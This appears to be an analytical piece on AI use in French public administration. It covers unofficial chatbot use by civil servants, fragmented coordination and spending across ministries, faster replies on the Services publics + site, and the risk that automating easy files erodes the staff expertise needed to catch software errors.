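By 2026 this problem had become much broader. Letier and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of public employees may use AI unofficially. The figure comes from a 2025 survey about local authorities, so it is a rough guide at best to hospitals or ministries. Still, it shows the limits of a sovereignty policy based mainly on bans. A tax office can ban foreign chatbots and still lose control of its data if employees paste letters into them on their own phones. The inspectors' first proposal is to give every public employee access to a secure general assistant.

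### Everyone builds their own

Coordination was weak when the series began. Etalab, the Dinum department responsible for data, had about thirty staff, four of whom worked on AI. The national AI coordinator's team consisted of little more than himself and a deputy. Administrations exchanged data through bilateral agreements, and Vermeillet was surprised to learn that they did not share a database of fraudulent bank details. She and Rambaud wanted a stronger Dinum and suggested the DGFiP as lead administration for finance.

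Two years later there was far more AI to coordinate. Letier and colleagues report that Dinum had counted over 140 AI products in central government, and that ministries had between zero and 74 projects each. They find that national management still does not encourage administrations to share tools. Among local authorities, 90% of the largest urban bodies, the *métropoles*, had started using AI, while 73% of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants had no project.

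Spending was also modest and scattered. Between 2023 and 2025, the ministries committed 26.2 million euros to AI, the employment service France Travail 18.7 million and Dinum 8.7 million. The inspectors warn that costs are hard to estimate and often exceed forecasts. They want shared computing infrastructure and standard contract clauses that let an administration change suppliers and keep its data.

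The reports did find gains. Staff who answer comments on the government's Services publics + site used AI to search documents, and the average response time fell from 19 days to 3. An earlier chatbot for the same task was built on Anthropic's Claude 2, and Rambaud and Vermeillet had dismissed it as marginal. They may have underestimated how much a dull task can matter to the person waiting for a reply.

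### What is left for staff to do

During the debate on the tax volume, Lavarde said that a public service she did not name had reported at a hearing that AI now handled all its easy files, leaving staff with only the difficult ones. She saw a risk of distress at work. Gacquerre and Sautarel both took up the point, but Vermeillet replied that tax officials seemed happy to keep the complex cases.

Both may be right, since an experienced tax inspector may enjoy a day of hard cases more than a benefits adviser whose hard cases involve people in crisis. Automating easy files also directly affects human primacy. New employees learn on these files, so if software handles them, the service will eventually have fewer people who know the work well enough to notice when the software is wrong.

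Letier and colleagues propose training all users in the opportunities and risks of AI, managers in project management, and specialists in technical subjects. They also want more discussion with staff before new tools arrive, which they say is still rare. These measures would help employees use AI sensibly, but employees will also need regular practice at doing the job without AI to be able to overrule it.
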